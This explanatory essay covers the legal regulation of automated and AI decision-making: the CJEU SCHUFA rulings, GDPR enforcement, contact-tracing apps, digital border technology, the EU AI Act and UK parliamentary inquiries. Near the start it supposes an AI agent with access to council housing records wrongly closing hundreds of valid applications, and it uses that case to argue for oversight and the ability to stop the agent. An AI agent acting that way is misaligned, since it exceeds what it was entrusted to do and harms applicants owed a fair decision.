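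The article does not define the phrase. It could mean that an organisation must take more precautions than usual, or that it is liable for any harm, however careful it was. The article mostly supports the first reading, since it calls for clear limits on what the system may decide and safeguards that work when the system behaves unexpectedly. Liability without fault would be a larger step, though some legal systems already impose it on people who keep dangerous animals.

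The article does not discuss AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with other software, but its reasoning extends to them. A council might give an agent access to its housing records and tell it to clear a backlog of applications. Nobody could list every step the agent might take, but the council could still restrict which records it may change, require an official to approve each refusal, and make sure staff can stop the agent and reverse its actions. If the council skipped these precautions and the agent closed hundreds of valid applications, the council couldn't excuse itself by saying nobody expected this.

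The case is harder if the council takes every precaution but its officials only have time to glance at each refusal. They are then much like a judge who always follows the score. By the article's logic, the council should probably slow the agent down or not use it for refusals at all, even if the backlog grows.

### European rulings on automated decisions

The European Union already had a rule on decisions made without human involvement when the 2019 article appeared. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first interpreted this rule in December 2023.

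The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court handling her case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

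The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Germany had a law on scoring, but the German court doubted that it was adequate because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

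For lenders, this means that having an employee who usually follows the score may no longer be enough to keep a decision outside Article 22, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court looked at what lenders did with the score, which is how McGregor and colleagues would judge a human in the loop. But it did not adopt their argument from individual reasons. It described how SCHUFA predicts behaviour by grouping a person with similar people, and did not treat that as a reason to ban the practice. Article 22 also has exceptions that the 2019 article would not allow for sentencing, and the GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate EU directive.

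The court dealt with trade secrets more fully in a 2025 case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

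The EU procedure goes well beyond what Loomis got in Wisconsin, where the company kept its calculation secret and the judge received a warning about the secrecy. An independent body can at least examine the calculation under the EU procedure, which is part of what McGregor and colleagues found missing in the American case.

The title of Janal (2026), *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* ("The principle of ineffectiveness in German Schufa case law"), suggests that German courts were slow to give the CJEU's rulings much effect. In October 2026, Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim to trade secrecy and held that the company must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. The judges criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof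 from consumers and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

Regulators have also begun to enforce Article 22 against employers and platforms. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and giving too little information about profiling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, reports that Uber had deactivated drivers without human review. The EDPB has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. In *Automated Recruitment*, Privacy Track expects regulators to examine whether recruiters genuinely review an algorithm's recommendations or just click to accept them.

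## Contact tracing, borders and the case for dedicated rules, 2020 to 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic gave governments an unusually good reason to adopt new technology quickly. In *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies*, McGregor (2022) uses contact-tracing apps as a case study to examine how well existing law guided those decisions.

In traditional contact tracing, a health worker asks an infected person whom they have met recently, then advises those people to isolate or get a test. This takes many staff and relies on people remembering their contacts and being willing to name them. With a contact-tracing app, nearby phones exchange Bluetooth signals, and users get an alert if someone they were near turns out to be infected. Some apps did little more than this. Others sent data to a central store where machine learning could be used to look for outbreaks, so whether an app counted as AI depended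 largely on the system behind it.

McGregor concludes that international law neither required states to use contact-tracing apps nor prohibited them from doing so. States have a duty of due diligence to protect life and health in a pandemic, but the European Court of Human Rights generally lets them choose how to protect life. McGregor thinks the law could leave states less choice if there were good evidence that a technology worked and that nothing simpler would do the same job, but there was often more speculation than evidence.

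### The Siracusa Principles applied to an app

The Siracusa Principles of 1984 are experts' guidance on when a state may restrict rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including during an epidemic. They are not a treaty. In an emergency, a state may formally suspend some of its obligations under the Covenant, which is called derogation. If it doesn't, any restriction has to pass a series of tests.

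It is useful to apply these tests to an app one at a time, though McGregor does not do so. Suppose a government wants everyone to install an app that records where they go and sends the record to a central database.

A clear and accessible law must authorise the restriction and specify who must install the app and what data it collects. A minister's announcement would not be enough. The government also needs a pressing need and an aim that the treaty recognises as legitimate. Public health qualifies, but only for measures "specifically aimed at preventing disease or injury" or at caring for the sick. This would cover slowing a deadly virus but not helping the police to find burglars.

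Proportionality, which bars the state from using more restrictive means than its purpose requires, is harder. If phones can keep their own list of Bluetooth contacts and send alerts without recording anyone's location, the government has no good reason to build the central database. It would also have to consider whether a voluntary app or more human tracers would work as well. In the spring of 2020 nobody had much evidence on either point, and the tests set no standard for how much evidence is enough.

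Finally, the restriction must leave the essence of the right intact and come with safeguards and effective remedies. For example, there would need to be a date for deleting the data, and a way for workers to complain if they lost shifts because their phones could not run the app.

### Design, distraction and reuse

McGregor sorts the risks of contact-tracing apps into three groups, one of which concerns an app's design and who can use it. Storing data centrally threatens privacy more than storing it on the phone does, especially if the data identifies people. A voluntary app can become compulsory in practice when employers or shops insist on it, which shuts out people without a smartphone. McGregor cites research alleging that Singapore encouraged workers in general to install its app but required certain groups of migrant workers to install it.

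Apps could also distract governments from other health measures. The American Civil Liberties Union said that automated alerts are useless without widespread, affordable and prompt testing. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, called the enthusiasm for apps "do-something-itis" and worried that it would let politicians avoid hard choices about health spending. Both warnings date from April 2020, and McGregor gives no figures showing that any country spent less on testing because it had an app.

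The evidence is firmer for the third group of risks, reuse of the data. Singapore's police could at first use the app's data in criminal investigations. After public opposition, the government limited this to serious offences such as kidnapping and terrorism. McGregor also discusses proposals to add vaccination certificates to tracing apps. The certificates would be used to decide who may travel or enter a building, which is very different from telling people they may be infected, but to users they could look like one more feature in an app they already had. McGregor raised the same worry in 2018, that changes in how an institution governs can pass for technical upgrades.

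### Britain's refusal to legislate

The UK government said that existing data protection law was enough for the risks of its planned app. In May 2020 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, disagreed, finding the law scattered across so many documents that the public could hardly tell what would happen to their data. The committee wanted an act of Parliament that limited access to the data and the purposes for using it, kept the data on people's phones, required its deletion and banned anyone from reconstructing it. It also proposed a Digital Contact Tracing Human Rights Commissioner to oversee the system, and regular reports to Parliament on whether it worked and how well it protected privacy. The committee thought there was time to pass such a law before the app's launch, but the government refused.

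McGregor then criticises a data protection impact assessment that she describes as "published on the Covid-19 app store". Her footnote cites the assessment for the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, a separate project that pooled health data to help plan the pandemic response, so her criticisms apply to the data store's assessment. It listed a breach of human rights law as a risk but did not assess that risk fully. When asked whether it would be appropriate to consult the people whose data it used, NHS England answered "no", partly because the work was urgent. It said that experts were involved but did not say who they were.

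These serious faults show how a privacy form can fail to address wider questions. But they do not show that the app's own assessment had the same faults. For Britain, McGregor's case against relying on data protection law for the app therefore rests mainly on the committee's report.

Britain's app became less intrusive without a new law. In June 2020 the government replaced its centralised design with one from Apple and Google that matched contacts on people's phones, partly because the two companies limited what a centralised app could do on their devices. The legal scholar Michael Veale, whom McGregor quotes, saw the dispute over tracing apps as a sign of how far such protections depend on the choices of a few huge corporations.

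### From existing law to dedicated rules

In 2022, McGregor still holds that existing law, in the form of the Siracusa Principles, could have dealt with many of the risks of contact tracing. She adds to the 2019 argument that there was "very little evidence" of states using the Principles. Some states paid almost no attention to the risks and took the chance to expand surveillance. Others treated data protection as if it were the whole of human rights.

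The GDPR protects personal data, but it does not address whether a government needs the technology or whether something else would do, and it has few rules on how public bodies buy from private firms. It concentrates on individuals and can miss harm to groups. McGregor thinks a law this specific can even narrow the debate, which is plausible because an official who has completed the required privacy assessment may well think nothing more is needed.

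This is a real change from the 2019 article, though McGregor does not withdraw anything in it. It also raises the question of why states that did not apply the existing rules would apply new ones. McGregor's answer is to put procedure first, so that other people find out about a technology in time to stop it.

McGregor wants public bodies to publish certain information before they adopt a technology, including what it is, what problem it is meant to solve and what alternatives they considered, including non-technological ones. They would also name the companies involved, explain how they vetted them and disclose any present or planned connection to AI. Publishing source code alone would not be enough. Australia, for example, released the code of its app but not the code that ran on the government's servers, which determined how the system processed the data. After the launch, independent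 reviewers would monitor the system, and its legal authority would expire on a fixed date unless the government justified it again. McGregor wants these steps to apply throughout the public sector and to be repeated in any rules made for pandemics, so that governments do not treat emergencies as exceptions.

McGregor calls for dedicated standards but warns against an "immediate reach" for comprehensive legislation. The politics and economics of the technology industry may produce a law that permits more than the one it replaces. Legislation limited to one technology dates quickly, but covering every technology can make it as abstract as the human rights treaties. Disclosure and review can start sooner than comprehensive legislation.

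Britain has since tried a version of the disclosure idea with a public register of algorithms used by government. In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript of evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, the barrister Louise Hooper said that the government had made the register mandatory but officials were not using it properly. She wanted the register backed by statute. Her evidence counts against the hope that disclosure can come well before legislation.

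Expiry dates seem the best of McGregor's three ideas for an emergency, because they let a government act quickly without making a permanent decision. But they only work if someone is willing to refuse an extension when the date arrives.

### The 2023 study of digital borders

The University of Essex and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) then worked together on technology at borders, with funding from the Swiss foreign ministry. The resulting study, *Digital Border Governance* (McGregor and Molnar, 2023), drew on published research, interviews and meetings with more than 70 experts. Petra Molnar is associate director of the Refugee Law Lab at York University.

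The experts came from campaign groups, universities and international organisations, and spoke on condition of anonymity. The study does not list border officials among them, and it takes governments' reasons mostly from regulations and strategy papers. McGregor and Molnar call it an initial mapping and say that official secrecy prevented them from giving a full picture. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong at a digital border, but it does not establish how often these problems occur.

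Some of the harm comes from surveillance that works as intended. People may take longer and more dangerous routes to avoid surveillance towers. Reports suggest that destination countries have passed drone sightings of boats to the coastguards of transit countries, which then returned the passengers to places where they risked arbitrary detention or torture. A fairer or more accurate drone would not prevent this harm, so McGregor and Molnar put a change in border policy ahead of any technical safeguard.

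Other tools may not do what they are meant to do. An EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl tried to detect lying travellers automatically, and its developers acknowledged that it would sometimes label truthful people deceptive. Someone could be denied asylum because of such a mistake. The study also describes algorithms that rate migrants' risk, which are used in deciding whether to detain them. Researchers in the United States warned that changing how the factors are weighted could lead to low-risk people being detained too.

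Data used for border control can harm people far from the border. Some migrants avoid clinics, schools and courts because immigration officers might obtain their records. In refugee camps, people may have to accept an iris scan to receive food, so it is hard to say they consent freely.

McGregor and Molnar recommend assessing a technology in two stages. The government would first publish a human rights impact assessment of the general idea, covering its legal basis, necessity and alternatives. It would compare products and suppliers only if the idea passed that assessment, and an independent body would assess the products and suppliers. The same rules would apply to equipment donated by a company or another state, which might otherwise not go through the checks on purchases. Oversight bodies could suspend a system, and complaints bodies could make binding decisions. The authority would have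 to explain the technology, because a migrant who has to hire an expert may be deported before the expert finishes.

The study also asks states to list and assess the systems they already have and, while they do so, to stop using any technology "which is alleged to produce human rights harms". Taken literally, this goes too far, since a single unsupported complaint could close every passport e-gate in a country. Requiring credible evidence of serious harm would be more workable.

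### Possible bans and the UN guidelines

McGregor and Molnar argue for abandoning some tools altogether. They cite the 2019 article for the principle that states should not use technology that circumvents human rights, even unintentionally. They would ban emotion recognition, including lie detectors, and want states to refrain from remote biometric identification at borders. They also object to risk assessments that sort people by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality.

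Nationality is the difficult case because immigration law already distinguishes between nationalities, for instance in deciding who needs a visa. Anyone proposing to ban the use of nationality in risk scores would need to explain why the score is worse than the visa rule. One possible answer is that the visa rule is public, while the score treats an individual as suspicious because of other people from the same country. The study does not discuss this.

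At the UN Secretary-General's request, OHCHR began to write guidelines on the subject. OHCHR's Ben Hayes was due to present a draft at an event in Geneva, according to a UN listing. In Verfassungsblog's *Human Rights and Digital Border Governance* (2025), Hayes says that the guidance builds on McGregor and Molnar's 2023 study. Under the guidance, states should carry out human rights impact assessments before deployment, and should not deploy AI systems that cannot demonstrably reduce the risks and comply with human rights law.

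In December 2025 Hayes still described the guidance as forthcoming, and it is unclear whether OHCHR has since issued a final text. The guidance will not bind states. Member states only took note of OHCHR's earlier *Recommended Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights at International Borders* (2014).

Hayes finds hardly any evidence that states carry out human rights impact assessments of border technology. The assessments are slow and technical, and the best-regarded guide to doing them for digital projects runs to 261 pages. At least 11 countries have also declared emergencies over migration in recent years, and some have renewed them repeatedly. This suggests that McGregor's expiry dates may not work well, since they depend on states actually considering whether to renew. In September 2026, Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* still reported growing concern about weak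 oversight of the technologies that governments use on migrants.

### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

When McGregor wrote in 2022, the EU's AI Act was still a draft. It came into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Article 27 comes closest to what she asked for. It requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score credit, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most systems the Act classes as high-risk. They must identify the people affected, the likely harms and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

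Like the assessment in the 2019 article, the one in Article 27 covers all fundamental rights, not only privacy. But Article 27 does not require the body to consider whether it needs the system or whether something simpler would do, a question McGregor had added by 2022. The body assesses itself and reports to a regulator, but does not have to publish the full result. The Act originally required these assessments from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control and credit scoring, so the duty may not apply for another year.

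The gap is wider at borders. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but it classes lie detectors for border officials as high-risk, which means it does not ban them, though other laws may. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, but its preamble excludes border control areas from that term. It also exempts national security entirely and requires less transparency for migration systems, as Verfassungsblog notes. McGregor and Molnar had objected that the draft left out the EU's existing migration databases. The final Act gave those systems until the end of 2030 to comply. McGregor's fear that dedicated laws might be permissive looks justified for migrants, although people applying for loans or public benefits in the EU should gain some new protection.

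The Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and requires states that join to manage risks to human rights, provide remedies and consider whether to ban some uses. The treaty's approach is close to the 2019 article's and, unlike the UN guidelines, the treaty binds the states that ratify it.

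The treaty has familiar weaknesses. It exempts national security, lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, and creates no court where an injured person could complain. Much of its wording is also as general as the wording Shany found unhelpful in other documents. It needs five ratifications to take effect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence in December 2025 that the UK had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

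### The UK committee asks again

Six years after seeking a law for one app, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a general AI bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the existing law "patchy and confused". The committee received more than 70 written submissions, including evidence about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities and others that flag workers for discipline without good cause. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator with "teeth" and a law that covers the entire AI supply chain and life cycle, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

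Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers emotions. The ban would bring Britain closer than the EU to McGregor and Molnar's position. The duties would legally require companies to do what is only expected of them under the UN Guiding Principles. The committee also thinks developers are too free to pass liability on to their customers, and wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. That would place less of a burden on a small council that buys software than the 2019 rule does.

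The UK government had already promised its own AI bill, but in evidence Parliament published in October 2025, a witness expected it to be very narrow. The government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would do little for someone whom a police force or benefits office had misjudged using an ordinary risk score.

The government had until mid-November 2026 to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but it is not clear whether it did. A new prime minister had taken office as the inquiry was ending, and in July the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet. The committee saw this as a chance to pursue economic growth while respecting rights.
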